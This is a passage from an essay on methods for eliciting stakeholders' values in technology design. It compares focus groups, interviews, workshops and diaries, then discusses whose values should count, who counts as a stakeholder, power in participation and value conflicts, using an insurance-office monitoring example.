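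Developers could still use a simulated claims handler to rehearse an interview, since this might expose a confusing question before a real person has to answer it. The simulated answers might even include a sore wrist, but they aren't evidence that anyone in this office has one.

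## What do group discussions add to interviews, and what do they distort?

The claims handler who thinks through hard claims away from her keyboard may believe the timeline would make only her look lazy. If two of her five colleagues in a group discussion describe the same problem, she learns that others share it, and the developers learn that it comes with a certain kind of work. But if the first colleague to speak says that only slackers mind being timed, she may keep quiet, and the notes will contain no objections.

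### Three kinds of meeting

People use "workshop" for almost any meeting with sticky notes, so it is more useful to sort these meetings by what they produce.

A focus group is a recorded conversation. It usually has six to eight participants and an experienced moderator who follows a topic guide, according to *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*. Baillie points out in *Exchanging focus groups for individual interviews when collecting qualitative data* that the material comes from participants talking to one another. In an interview, the researcher's questions set the agenda. An analyst can look for themes in both, but the members of a group have heard each other's answers. If six claims handlers in one room call the timeline unfair, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to six. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* explains that researchers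 therefore typically treat the group, rather than the person, as the unit of analysis.

In a design workshop, participants make things such as sketches, models or a board covered in cards. The claims handlers might cut up a printout of the timeline and assemble a version they would accept. This helps people who find it easier to show what they want than to explain it, but somebody still has to interpret the result. If the handlers cut out the word "pause", they may be objecting to the label or to the measurement.

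In a deliberative meeting, people reach a judgement after hearing reasons for and against. For example, the claims handlers could each rate three versions of the tool, discuss the values behind their ratings and then rate the versions again. Verdiesen and Dignum (2023), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, used this kind of process with two panels of experts from the armed forces, foreign policy, campaigning organisations and industry. Discussing values changed how acceptable the panel members found the different ways of deploying the weapon. An ordinary focus group can't show such a change, because nobody records participants' views beforehand.

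### What people gain from hearing one another

Group discussions let colleagues challenge each other's answers. In an interview, only the interviewer can do that, and the interviewer has probably never handled a claim. Suppose one claims handler says that thinking time should count as work, and another replies that anybody could then stare out of the window and call it thinking. The first has to say how a manager could tell the difference, and she might suggest counting only the time when a claim is open on her screen. That would give the developers a better requirement than either handler brought to the meeting.

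Market researchers have compared groups with interviews more directly than designers have. Stokes and Bergin (2006), in *Methodology or ‘Methodolatry’?*, held four focus groups and eight individual interviews in the same week about whether an Italian design for folding spectacle frames would sell better as ordinary glasses or as sunglasses. Both methods identified the main reasons people buy glasses. The groups supplied more background, such as people's use of ready-made reading glasses as a cautious first step towards a proper pair. The sunglasses groups also split into supporters and opponents of the design. The opponents objected to its taste and style, but began to doubt their own judgement when the moderator revealed near the end that it was Italian.

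Groups may also help people to talk about sensitive subjects, though most of us would expect to be franker in private. Guest, Namey and colleagues tested this in a randomised study, *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews* (2017). FHI 360, where several of them worked, gives the details in *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*. The researchers assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to one of 40 focus groups or one of 40 interviews about health. Participants shared ten kinds of sensitive personal information without prompting, and all ten came up more often in the groups. Mental illness, for instance, came up 15 times in the groups and six times in the interviews.

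But the groups contained 310 men and the interviews only 40. Relative to the number of men taking part, mental illness came up about three times as often in the interviews. The result therefore shows that a group session is more likely than an interview to contain a disclosure, not that a given man is more likely to make one. (The person asking the questions was a white woman, which may have made the one-to-one interviews more awkward.)

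The groups also produced barely more ideas than the interviews. When asked about common health problems in their community, the men named 31 different ones in the 40 interviews and 32 in the 40 groups. A team that wants a long list is therefore better off interviewing 40 people than assembling 300 for group discussions.

### Agreement that isn't there

To check what the groups had hidden, Stokes and Bergin also interviewed eight participants alone, two from each group, almost immediately after the discussions. All eight began by saying that they closely agreed with their group, that the others had not swayed them and that they had spoken up when they disagreed. Detailed questions showed that this wasn't true for most of them, and the recordings confirmed it. They disagreed with many of the group's views and had said little about it at the time. They admitted that they had often agreed out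 of politeness, and thought others had done the same.

An early remark caused much of the distortion in the groups on ordinary glasses. Somebody said that the frames looked cheap and plastic. The group then assumed that they came from the Far East, were disposable and would do only as a spare pair, and took these assumptions as confirmation that the frames were cheap. Yet individuals who liked a particular model stayed interested when they heard that it cost much more than the group had guessed. In the separate interviews, people considered cheapness as one issue among several. They also revealed, as the groups had not, that many resisted wearing glasses because it meant admitting that they were getting older.

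The study is small, and one researcher ran every session and interpreted the results, so his expectations could have influenced both. It also concerned spectacles, and people may defend a moral conviction more stubbornly than an opinion about plastic. But contradicting a stranger about sunglasses carries almost no risk, whereas the claims handler would have to contradict people she works with every day, possibly in front of someone who writes her appraisal.

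Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices*, recorded how often patients, relatives, health professionals and policy experts voiced agreement when asked about a new device for surgery on brain haemorrhages. Eighteen people joined focus groups, 17 gave interviews and 43 completed a survey. To put people at ease, each kind of participant first met separately, then joined a mixed group. In the mixed groups, expressions of agreement made up 18 per cent of what people did in the conversation, and expressions of support another 8 per cent. The interviews consisted almost entirely of questions and answers. Woudstra and colleagues conclude that focus groups are useful for reaching a decision quickly. That is probably right, but Stokes and Bergin's interviews make it hard to know how much of the agreement would last after people left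 the group.

The interviews produced 58 themes, compared with 34 from the focus groups and 42 from the survey. The interviews produced more than the focus groups partly because they took more time. The 28 interviews mostly lasted about an hour each, while the five focus groups lasted 45 minutes each, less than four hours in total. The researchers spent 315 hours preparing, holding and analysing the interviews and 95 hours on the focus groups, which is about five and a half hours per theme for the interviews and three for the focus groups. For a team with only 95 hours available, focus groups look rather better than the theme totals suggest.

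The moderator can also distort a discussion. If the claims handlers complain about the timeline for ten minutes and the moderator asks, "So this is about privacy?", they may well agree because it is partly true and they want to move on. The moderator and the participants then say "privacy" for the rest of the hour, and an analyst will find the word throughout the transcript even though the moderator introduced it.

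A researcher can limit these effects by asking people to write down their views before anyone speaks and by talking to some of them alone afterwards. Holding the discussion in writing online may also help. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* describes 24 focus groups with women about medical risk in pregnancy. The groups that met online in writing were more likely to contain a dissenting opinion than those whose members could see each other. However, the statistical evidence was weak, and the researchers advise caution because they made many comparisons.

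Woudstra and colleagues went further by adding a second round of interviews, in which the interviewer presented each person with other participants' opinions, without names, and asked for a response. This let patients respond to surgeons without facing them. More than one kind of participant discussed 58 per cent of the themes in that round, compared with 35 per cent in the mixed focus groups. Interviews can therefore include an exchange of opinions, though this takes patience, and the second round produced no new themes.

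### Stories without an ending

Groups can also discuss value scenarios, but these usually tell the whole story. In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, Liao and Muller (2019) used design fictions, which are stories in which some future technology is already in use. They left the important part blank for participants to fill in.

In one of their stories, two parents return to full-time work and need a nanny for an extra hour or two at the end of the day. They visit an online "Bot Store", copy the settings that close friends chose for their robot, and start to change them. The story breaks off as they consider attributes such as personality, skin colour and gender, and resumes when they have made their choices and are looking forward to the robot's arrival. Participants supply the missing part. Shopping is familiar, so nobody has to discuss values in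 the abstract, and the friends' settings prompt participants to compare their own values with somebody else's.

Liao and Muller tried the stories with six volunteers, who gave interviews or wrote their own versions, and with a short group workshop. The interviews were better at bringing out people's reasons, and the writers went further into what happened afterwards. Because the workshop group might have struggled to agree on one robot, Liao and Muller asked its members instead to list the features that the shop should let customers choose. The list could include everyone's concerns, but it left disagreements unresolved until someone has to set the defaults.

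Some values that emerged, such as trust and accountability, were familiar from value sensitive design. Others, including family traditions and the child's social development, were specific to childcare. Participants differed widely in how much autonomy and privacy they wanted from the robot.

Another story asked how the owner of an apple orchard should choose between robots and migrant workers. Some participants rejected the choice, and one solution was to employ people to pick the most expensive varieties and use robots for the rest. A survey with only those two options would have recorded a preference for one or the other without revealing that the question was badly put. Liao and Muller present all this as preliminary, and with so few participants, their comparison of interviews, writing and group work is best read as an impression.

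### From a story to a threshold: the COPD app

Stories and discussions bring out values, but an app has to give specific advice for a particular level of a particular symptom. Ziegfeld and colleagues, at the research organisation TNO, tried to turn values into such advice using groups throughout. Their example was Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease in which symptoms can suddenly flare up. The patient answers twelve questions and measures blood oxygen, lung function and temperature. A statistical model estimates the risk of a flare-up, and the app gives advice that ranges from breathing techniques to contacting a health professional immediately. Advice that is too cautious fills surgeries with people who could have stayed at home, while advice that isn't cautious enough can leave someone seriously ill.

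The team began with a focus group of a general practitioner, a GP's assistant, a pharmacist and two patients, who described their experiences and dilemmas. It used these accounts to create two personas, fictional patients with different experiences, opinions and values. It also wrote three value scenarios about dilemmas the app could cause. All three concerned responsibility, because that had worried the focus group most, and specified in advance how the app would behave.

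Three people from the team's institute then tried the scenarios in a two-hour pilot workshop. For each scenario, the facilitator asked how the app should behave and why, and which considerations mattered. Participants spent five minutes writing their thoughts on sticky notes before anyone spoke, so that confident speakers would have less influence.

After one participant remarked that "A COPD patient shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough", the group discussed how an app that responds only to symptoms may give a smoker more appointments than a non-smoker who looks after herself but would like to see a doctor occasionally, perhaps for company. When the facilitator asked whether the app should take smoking into account, one participant said that people were entitled to keep it private and might hide it if they felt judged. Another answered that an app that ignored smoking and exercise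 would relieve symptoms without addressing their causes, which would be bad for the patient and for the health service. Groups are good for this kind of exchange because participants hear objections to positions that are easy to hold when nobody challenges them.

The researchers used thematic analysis to arrive at ten values: trustworthiness, patient autonomy, patient well-being, sustainable healthcare, responsibility, pressure on healthcare, privacy, transparency, fairness and tradition. The participants had found it hard to name values, even with a list, and mostly gave examples and reflections instead. The facilitator translated these into values and checked them with the participants where possible, and the researchers categorised the rest afterwards. The ten names are therefore largely the researchers' interpretation of what three colleagues said.

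To make the values specific enough for an app, the team took three of them (autonomy, well-being and pressure on healthcare) and used published research to break each into "contributors". A contributor is something measurable that affects a value for better or worse, as pain and stress affect well-being. Some contributors affect one another, as when pain disturbs sleep, and some contribute to two values, as social support does to autonomy and well-being.

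A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD then worked through these contributors on a board for two and a half hours. Each picked the contributors that should matter most to the app's advice, and together they settled on three. They placed these along an arrow on the board, leaving larger gaps where one mattered much more than the next. Each contributor also had a paper strip with a five-point scale. On each point, the group placed one or more coloured poker chips for the advice it would accept: green for care at home without medication, yellow for self-treatment with medication, and red for contacting a health professional that day. Finally, the group considered combinations of contributors and unusual cases.

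The most useful contribution may have been a blank card. The prepared set included pain, but the participants said that pain usually matters less in COPD than shortness of breath, which was missing, so they added it. Nobody had time to make a scale for it, and they borrowed the one for urgency. This was practical, though a rating of urgency already comes close to saying how soon somebody should see a doctor. Therapy adherence, meaning whether patients follow their treatment, was also among the final three. (Ziegfeld and colleagues contradict themselves on the remaining place. They list lifestyle among the three, but later say that the group left it out because it overlapped with therapy adherence.)

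The group agreed that when a combination of factors leads to conflicting advice, the app should give the most cautious advice. If a patient's breathing calls for medication and her adherence calls for a doctor, the app tells her to contact a doctor. The participants said they wanted to prevent illness and be on the safe side.

The rule has consequences the group may not have intended. The careful spacing along the arrow no longer affects the advice, because the app sends the patient to the doctor whenever any one contributor indicates it, however low that contributor is on the board. Adding contributors can only make the app more cautious. Suppose each contributor alone would send a patient to the doctor on one day in ten, and that they vary independently. With three contributors, the app would send her on about 27 days in a hundred, and with ten, on about 65. Real symptoms tend to worsen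 together, so the increase would be smaller, but the app could still send people to the doctor for almost every cough.

The group also refused to let the app consider staff shortages, because a shortage should not limit the care a patient receives. This refusal and the rule about caution left very little influence for pressure on healthcare, one of the three values the researchers had introduced. That might be the right answer, but it came from three people who work in healthcare, one of them also a patient, and nobody present was responsible for allocating appointments across a region.

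It is also unclear how firmly the participants meant this. They said that shortages of staff and medicines are uncommon in COPD care, and one said that cancer would be entirely different. A shortage might change their view if it rested on an assumption about supply, but should not if it was a matter of principle. Ziegfeld and colleagues sensibly recommend that facilitators identify and record such assumptions.

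They consider the method effective at making values concrete, and participants do seem to have used the board to reach clear decisions in an afternoon. But they had no comparison group, so they can't say whether an ordinary discussion or a set of interviews would have worked as well. They also didn't build a model from the results, and they say they don't yet know how to express the chips and the reasons behind them mathematically. They call for tests with more representative participants.

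### Diaries of things that went wrong

TNO's participants reacted to situations that researchers had written. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), a study at Delft University of Technology, instead used situations from participants' own experience. Twelve academics who used language models in their research kept a "misalignment diary" for two weeks. When a model's response didn't fit the situation, they recorded what they had wanted, what the model produced, what they did about it and how it ended.

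They then met in four groups of three, mostly online, for about three hours. Each person presented two diary entries, and the group discussed what had happened, then why it mattered and what value was at stake. The researchers gave them a definition of values and some examples, but no list, to avoid suggesting answers. Each group then chose one kind of problem, restated it as a goal, picked pictures to show how working with the model should feel, and designed controls for it.

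Many entries concerned plain errors, such as invented references or code that didn't work although a model had called it "bulletproof". Others involved a judgement. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and received mostly American material. Another asked for advice on a study of people with mental health problems, and the model suggested that if the study avoided people in the middle of a crisis, it would not be true to their lived experience. This participant later compared using a language model to herding goats, because some wander off for no clear reason, and wanted clearer signs of when this was about to happen.

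The groups named values such as research integrity, nuance, human care and sustainability. Their designs included a world map showing where an answer's material came from, with a compass to point the model elsewhere, and sliders for trading one value against another. One participant proposed a daily limit on use. Several groups considered not using the model a good response, like the Korean Christians who wanted no AI in their prayers.

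The diary protects participants from some of what happened to the spectacle wearers. Each participant arrives with a written record of a real event, so the first speaker can't easily shape what the others say they experienced. This protection ends when the group has to choose a single problem. Arzberger and colleagues mainly analysed the diaries and designs and used the transcripts only selectively, so we can learn little from their results about who persuaded whom.

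The study also defined misalignment very broadly, so some of its findings were predictable without a workshop, such as researchers' dislike of invented references. It reports that participants often struggled to connect an incident with a value, and a value with a feature, and some of the proposed controls were vague about what they would do. All twelve participants came through the study team's own academic networks, and people so used to analysing their work may find this kind of diary easier to keep than most people would.

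A diary also requires a system that people can already use. The claims handlers could note every phone call that the timeline labelled as a pause, and would probably fill several pages in a week. But they could only start once a trial version was running, and by then the company would already have paid for part of the system.

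## Whose values should count, and who decides?

Suppose the insurance company's developers interview all forty of its managers, and 28 say it is important to watch older staff more closely. Even if the managers answered honestly and their interviews were coded correctly, the developers shouldn't build a timeline that flags everyone over fifty. This is Van de Poel's case of people who find it important to discriminate, and hardly anyone would dispute his verdict. But the developers learned from the same kind of interview that claims handlers care about privacy, so they need a reason to act on that finding while rejecting what the managers said.

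### What interviews can't establish

Manders-Huits (2010), in *What Values in Design?*, developed this problem into an objection to value sensitive design. The article also forms a chapter of her thesis, *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology*. Her central argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Interviews and surveys show what people value.
2. What people value may be morally wrong, or may be a mere preference.
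3. So interviews and surveys cannot, on their own, show what designers should build a system to support.

Manders-Huits finds no method in value sensitive design for distinguishing genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". She says that practitioners who take stakeholders' values as their moral guide risk the naturalistic fallacy, which is deriving what ought to be from what is. (G. E. Moore, who introduced the term, used it for attempts to define goodness as some natural property, such as pleasantness.) Friedman and her co-authors also warn against the fallacy, but they add that values depend on people's interests and desires within a culture. Manders-Huits considers this a sociologist's account of values, not a moral one.

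The argument works against a team that builds whatever the most stakeholders ask for. It is weaker against a team that takes the conceptual investigation seriously, because that investigation can include moral reasoning. Suppose the team accepts that an employer should not humiliate its staff, and the interviews show that claims handlers find the timeline humiliating. The principle and the finding together give the team a moral reason to change the timeline. Interviews could not have proved the principle, but without them the team might not have known that it applied. Manders-Huits's remaining complaint is that value sensitive design doesn't explain clearly enough how conceptual and empirical investigations fit together.

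Manders-Huits also doubts that findings about stakeholders' values are as reliable as they look. Her example is an online system that advises patients with aneurysms without revealing how it reaches its advice or what the alternatives are. If a study found that many stakeholders feared for their autonomy, some of them might have misunderstood the system, others might mean something different by "autonomy", and all of them might change their minds after using it. In a real study of web users, 67 per cent were worried about security and 49 per cent about privacy. She asks whether the 67 per cent all had the same idea of security, and how anyone should compare the two figures. She would rather have stakeholders discuss their values critically than fill in a survey.

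Preferences that don't sound moral can still be evidence of moral values, so a team that discards them at the start can miss something important. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* criticises some authors for counting morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. It proposes that moral values are those that override others, while things like cost and user satisfaction matter only in trade-offs. But a nursing-home resident may insist on choosing when she has her tea because it is one of the few things she still decides for herself, and a team that crossed tea off the list would lose its best evidence about her autonomy.

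### Needs have the same gap

Human-centred designers can't avoid the objection by asking about needs, because a need is always a need for something. If a manager needs to see names on the timeline, there is some goal he can't reach without them. A designer can confirm this by watching him work, but the need is equally real whether he wants to help staff who are falling behind or to build a case against the two oldest employees.

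Some needs seem to justify themselves because the moral premise behind them is so widely accepted that it goes unnoticed. Nobody asks why the claims handler should be able to rest an injured wrist, because almost everyone already agrees that work shouldn't injure people. That may be why human-centred design can manage without ethical theory much of the time. The designers of a ticket machine, for example, don't have to defend the goal of buying a ticket.

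According to *Human-centered design for global health equity*, supporters of human-centred design generally hold that pragmatic redesign can deal with many of the value conflicts that emerge in use. This is reasonable when a new version gives both sides what they want, but it doesn't help a team decide whether it should try to satisfy a manager who wants to get rid of his older staff.

### Five places to look for an answer

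Van de Poel considers five possible sources for the values a system should serve, and finds that none of them is enough alone.

Designers' values will influence the product whether they like it or not, so they should at least be aware of them. But designers have biases and blind spots, and other people have to live with the results. Van de Poel considers it unjust to rely on the designers' values alone. Borning and Muller (2012) criticised researchers for often leaving their own values out of their reports, and so claiming more authority and impartiality than they have. Jacobs and Huldtgren take up this criticism in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018) and recommend that researchers state their moral principles at the start and keep to them. This makes a project easier to judge, but a developer who announces that she puts productivity before privacy has told the staff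 what to expect without justifying that priority.

Manders-Huits would add a "values advocate" to the team, who explains why the team includes some stakeholders and leaves out others, and questions its design choices. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of such proposals, describes a strong version of the role, in which the advocate deliberately builds values into the design as well as discovering them. The advocate needs some independence for this to work, which may be difficult in the insurance office, where her employer would probably be the company that wants the timeline.

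Van de Poel calls stakeholders' values very important but not enough, since stakeholders disagree and may overlook a value that matters. There are two reasons to listen to them, and the objection from the naturalistic fallacy affects only the first. The first is that stakeholders know things designers don't, such as how often the software mistakes a phone call for a pause, though they can be wrong about such things. The second is that they have a claim to decide some matters that are their own. An adult may refuse a sensible medical treatment, and her doctor has to respect the refusal even if it is a mistake. The claims handler might get lighter work if her manager knew about her tablets, but whether to tell him is up to her. This kind of authority doesn't depend on being right, but it has limits. The managers' authority over their own working day doesn't extend to how the company treats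 a colleague of sixty.

**A moral theory** could supply the missing moral premise, but moral theories conflict and philosophers don't agree on which is correct. Van de Poel still thinks these theories can help people understand particular values. Others want designers to rely on theory much more heavily.

**An official list of principles.** Van de Poel's example is the list from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI. A committee's endorsement of a value is another fact about what people think, so the same gap remains. An official list may still reflect a legitimate consensus in society, which gives it a standing that a developer's opinion lacks. The human-rights roadmap has a similar advantage. The main practical weakness of an official list is that it is general. "Fairness" could mean many things in the insurance office, and a general list will miss values that matter only in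 one setting, as the study of prayer showed. Van de Poel would therefore combine such a list with values collected from the people concerned.

**An AI system that elicits values.** A system could in principle learn values from people's answers or behaviour, but it would need some way to tell which of those values deserve support. Its builders would have to give it a moral theory, or at least some assumptions about what a value is, which would return them to the original question. Van de Poel adds that such a system could unlearn values as well as learn them. Suppose the timeline's model treats every correction from a claims handler as a sign that she cares about being judged fairly. If nobody acts on her corrections for a month and she gives up making them, the model might wrongly infer that fairness no longer matters to her.

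Van de Poel thinks a pragmatic combination of all five sources would partly help a team. It would certainly miss less than any one source would. But a team with five sources also has more chances to find one that supports what it already wanted to do.

### The case for an explicit ethical theory

Jacobs and Huldtgren accept that stakeholders can help identify which values matter, and may suggest how to balance them. But they argue that the moral justification should come from ethical theory, and consider which kind of theory would suit designers.

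A very general principle, such as "produce the most good overall", is too abstract to settle whether an eight-minute pause should appear on a manager's screen. The team might instead compare the timeline with a clear case, such as a supervisor who follows workers to the toilet, which most people would condemn. But to say that the cases are alike, the team needs a principle that connects them, for instance that an employer shouldn't monitor people's bodily needs.

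Jacobs and Huldtgren therefore recommend a "mid-level" theory, typically a small set of principles for one field, each binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. Their examples include Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics, and the capability approach, which asks what people are really able to do and be. The theory should explain what morality is for, provide grounds for moral claims, and be simple enough for people who aren't ethicists.

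Such principles are attractive because people can agree on them for different reasons. A utilitarian and a Kantian disagree about the foundations of morality, but both can support respect for autonomy. They may still disagree about a hard case. If a trial showed that the timeline identified exhausted employees early and prevented ten breakdowns a year, the utilitarian might override the staff's refusal to use it, and the Kantian might not. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people rank and balance the principles differently. They also let designers choose their ethical theory, so a company could choose the one that raises the fewest objections to its product.

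Several projects have built a particular theory into the method. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes Aimee van Wynsberghe's version for healthcare robots, which uses four elements of care ethics: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* builds on the capability approach.

Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, started from Catholic Social Teaching, the part of Catholic doctrine about human dignity and the good of society. They searched existing social media for features that uphold its principles and documented seven reusable designs. They then interviewed 24 technology researchers and practitioners, who found that the designs generally expressed the intended virtues and liked how they encouraged intentional conversations and personal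 connections. The study usefully shows that designers can base an interface on a moral tradition. But experts' agreement that a feature expresses a Catholic virtue doesn't show that a platform should impose that feature on users who aren't Catholic. Conwill and colleagues reply in part that this teaching addresses anyone concerned with social justice, and that designers can use their process with other traditions.

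The founders of value sensitive design don't choose a moral theory because, as *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* reports, Friedman and Hendry find moral debate "rife with disagreement". They offer their list of values as a starting point and admit that it is incomplete. This keeps the method open to people with different moral outlooks, but it also requires each team to supply its own reasons, and the objection is that many teams don't.

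### Are any values universal?

A team could avoid choosing between moral outlooks if some values were common to everyone. Friedman and her co-authors once argued that some are, citing a large body of psychological and anthropological research. They later softened this claim, and Friedman and Hendry say that value sensitive design has no definitive answer on whether any values are universal.

Borning and Muller argued in 2012 that the method should not presume universal values, and did not need to take a position on whether they exist. Jacobs and Huldtgren agree, and add that even if everyone held a value, this would not show that they should hold it. People can also deny that any value is held by everyone and still believe that some moral claims are valid everywhere. For example, someone can believe that slavery was always wrong while accepting that not every society has thought so.

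Practical problems remain even when everyone uses the same word. Manders-Huits points out that any culture can endorse human dignity, but people in one may think it requires equal treatment, while people in another may use it to justify treating men and women differently. Friedman and Peter Kahn proposed a "middle position", that designs should be robust enough to support a universal value but adaptable enough for different cultures to use them in their own way. Manders-Huits calls this "buck-passing", because designers must still decide which local interpretations to support.

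Her criticism is strongest when adaptation means letting the powerful define the value. A monitoring tool might let each regional manager adjust its privacy setting to local custom. In an office where custom lets managers read their staff's messages, the setting would adapt to that too. But when a calendar lets each user choose which holidays appear, local variation harms nobody, and there is little reason to insist on a single interpretation. Whether a design should adapt to local values depends on who is harmed when it does, and Borning and Muller's more modest position at least leaves a team free to investigate that.

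### A test for values

Van de Poel thinks people might agree on what counts as a proper argument for a value, though he doesn't expect them to agree on a list of values. Under his proposed test, a property of a thing in a particular context is a value if having that property corresponds to a *pro tanto* reason for a favourable attitude towards the thing. A *pro tanto* reason counts in favour of something but can be outweighed by stronger reasons against it.

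In his example, a car's safety is a reason to respond to it favourably. Being dangerous is not a reason, and being red probably isn't either, though it might be for a fire engine, which other drivers need to notice quickly.

Suppose a timeline flags everyone over fifty. A manager who says "I like it" has reported an attitude but hasn't given a reason. He might add that older staff work more slowly, which the team can check. If that is false, he has no reason. If it is true, it supports at most a measure of how long claims take, which would also apply to slow workers of thirty. He still has no reason to favour a design that singles people out by age.

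The test is less useful for the claims handler's complaint. There is a reason to hide her pauses, because doing so protects her privacy, and a reason to show them, because doing so could help the company pay people for the hours they work. Both properties pass, and the test doesn't indicate which should take priority. Its standard is low enough that a great many properties will pass.

The test also can't settle a disagreement about what counts as a reason. The Korean Christians who wanted no AI in their prayers thought its presence made prayer less authentic. An atheist colleague might see no reason to object except that it upsets people. So the test rules out a few bad claims and gives structure to the rest of the argument. It is still better than counting votes, because anyone who wants a feature has to explain what is good about it in terms that others can examine.

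Van de Poel suggests that people examine values together through moral deliberation, and says that the need for this examination doesn't make designers or their clients the judges of moral value. Participants should also stay open to values that no stakeholder mentioned. It is therefore important who takes part in the deliberation.

### Is everyone a stakeholder?

The definition of an indirect stakeholder could cover almost anyone, and value sensitive design leaves each team to judge whom to include. Manders-Huits thinks that a method concerned with moral values has to identify stakeholders more thoroughly than ordinary product design does. A company can't claim to have treated a group fairly if it never noticed that the product affected them, even if the product is useful and sells.

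Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, test the definition on software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They take value sensitive design to hold that a team should value someone's perspective if and only if that person interacts with the system or is affected by it. A judge who uses the software qualifies, but so does the owner of a for-profit prison, because he will make more money if the software exaggerates the risk of reoffending and courts send more people to prison. Ajmani and colleagues think most people would object to giving him a voice in the design, yet the definition provides no grounds for leaving him out.

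The definition also excludes people who arguably belong. Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected to make policy for them. It never uses the system, and it lives several light years away, so nothing on Earth can affect it. Under the definition it isn't a stakeholder, even though it has the right to decide whether courts may use the system. The example uses an alien because angry voters might remove a human legislator from office, so she could be said to be affected by the system.

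Ajmani and colleagues then try to fix the definition using one from management research, in which a stakeholder is someone to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. They conclude that this excludes the prison owner and includes the alien. They also test a version based on critical race theory, which studies how racism operates through laws and institutions. This version keeps the original definition but gives priority to people from marginalised groups, so a previously convicted person from a racial minority would take precedence over the prison owner.

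These repairs are less secure than the criticism. Ajmani and colleagues stipulate that the prison owner isn't paying for the software. If he were, the software would have a contractual obligation to him, and he would count as a stakeholder again. It is also odd to say that the system has an obligation to the alien, which has no interest in what happens on Earth. The alien has authority over the system, which is a different relationship. The version based on critical race theory does rank stakeholders, but only people who accept its moral premise will accept the ranking. Ajmani and colleagues see an advantage in stating that premise openly, so that readers can challenge it.

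A defender of value sensitive design could also say that "valuing" a perspective is ambiguous, because a team can listen to someone without giving his interests any weight. For example, it might interview the prison owner to find out how he profits from false predictions, then design the software so that he can't. In the insurance office, the manager who wants to watch older staff will have access to the dashboard, so the team should hear from him so that it can design the dashboard to prevent this.

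### Taking part without deciding

The same ambiguity can work against the people a project is meant to help, because a company can listen to them at length without changing anything.

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and her colleagues distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images for a model participate through work, often without knowing what the model is for. Participation as justice requires lasting relationships and a real share of power. Sloane and her colleagues warned that companies could use the word "participation" for any of the three and take credit for justice. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and colleagues examined published projects and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. They found that projects mostly consulted people on limited questions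 and seldom let them share in the main decisions. Twelve interviews is a small sample, but researchers who publish on participation probably care about it more than most developers do, so ordinary practice may well be worse.

Practitioners of value sensitive design have conceded much of this. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) put power first among their *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, writing that, with a few exceptions, the method's theory and projects have not directly addressed it. Many projects assumed that the team's own practices, the organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing. They also acknowledge that researchers hold power over participants, because researchers decide whom to hear, in what order, and what counts as a finding. The workshop itself illustrates the difficulty, since the 41 researchers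 who met to plan the future of a method for respecting other people's values came from Australia, Europe and the United States.

Power also affects what happens after stakeholders are included. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may suit the powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised groups and future generations. The people who run the project may not have much power either. *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) looks at power beyond the single design team. For example, the insurance company may agree to delete short pauses, then learn that its supplier sells the same software to two hundred firms and won't change it for one.

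Some people reasonably defend consulting stakeholders without giving them decision-making power. A developer who learns that medical reports count as pauses can fix the fault even if the claims handlers have no vote. Stakeholders may also lack the knowledge to judge a complicated system, as Manders-Huits notes, and some don't want to attend design meetings. A vote also doesn't ensure that the result is right. If the 40 managers and 15 claims handlers voted together on whether to flag older staff, the 28 managers who want to would be a majority on their own.

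These are good reasons to limit what a vote can decide and to protect some rights from it altogether, but weaker reasons to leave the remaining decisions with the company, whose managers are no less likely to be wrong and have more to gain from keeping to the timeline. A project would be more honest if it told participants before the first meeting which decisions they can make, which they can only advise on, and who can overrule them. Friedman and colleagues make the related suggestion that researchers identify when forces beyond their control prevent the change they wanted.

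Some employees already have a legal say in such decisions. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technical devices that monitor staff behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Under a rule like this, the claims handlers' representatives could refuse the ten-minute threshold and the company would have to negotiate. But a works council represents employees, so the customers whose claims the staff will rush have no seat on it. The council could also give up the privacy of the one colleague who takes tablets at eleven and three in exchange for a pay rise.

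## What can designers do when values conflict?

Even if everyone in the insurance office agreed about which values matter, those values could still conflict. A claims handler can't contest a label unless the system can show her why the model counted part of her afternoon as a pause. That requires a detailed record of her afternoon, but the software was supposed to keep very little to protect her privacy. ISO's standard leaves it to the team to weigh her ability to contest the label against her privacy.

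### Conflicts between values and disagreements between people

Van de Poel distinguishes conflicts between two values from conflicts between stakeholders over values. A car, for example, should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy, but the lighter it has to be, the harder it is to include airbags and anti-lock brakes. Even a designer working alone would face this conflict. A conflict between stakeholders arises if some of them think sustainability is irrelevant to the car, or matters much less than safety.

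He lists four things people may disagree about. The examples and suggestions in the table are invented.

| Subject of disagreement | Example from the insurance office | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a value is relevant | A manager says privacy is for people's homes, not for office software | Evidence that the timeline reveals illness |
| How much it matters | Everyone accepts privacy, but the manager puts accurate pay first | Comparing specific versions of the tool |
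| How to conceive of it | One handler wants her pauses hidden, another wants to choose who sees them | Hiding pauses by default and letting each person share them |
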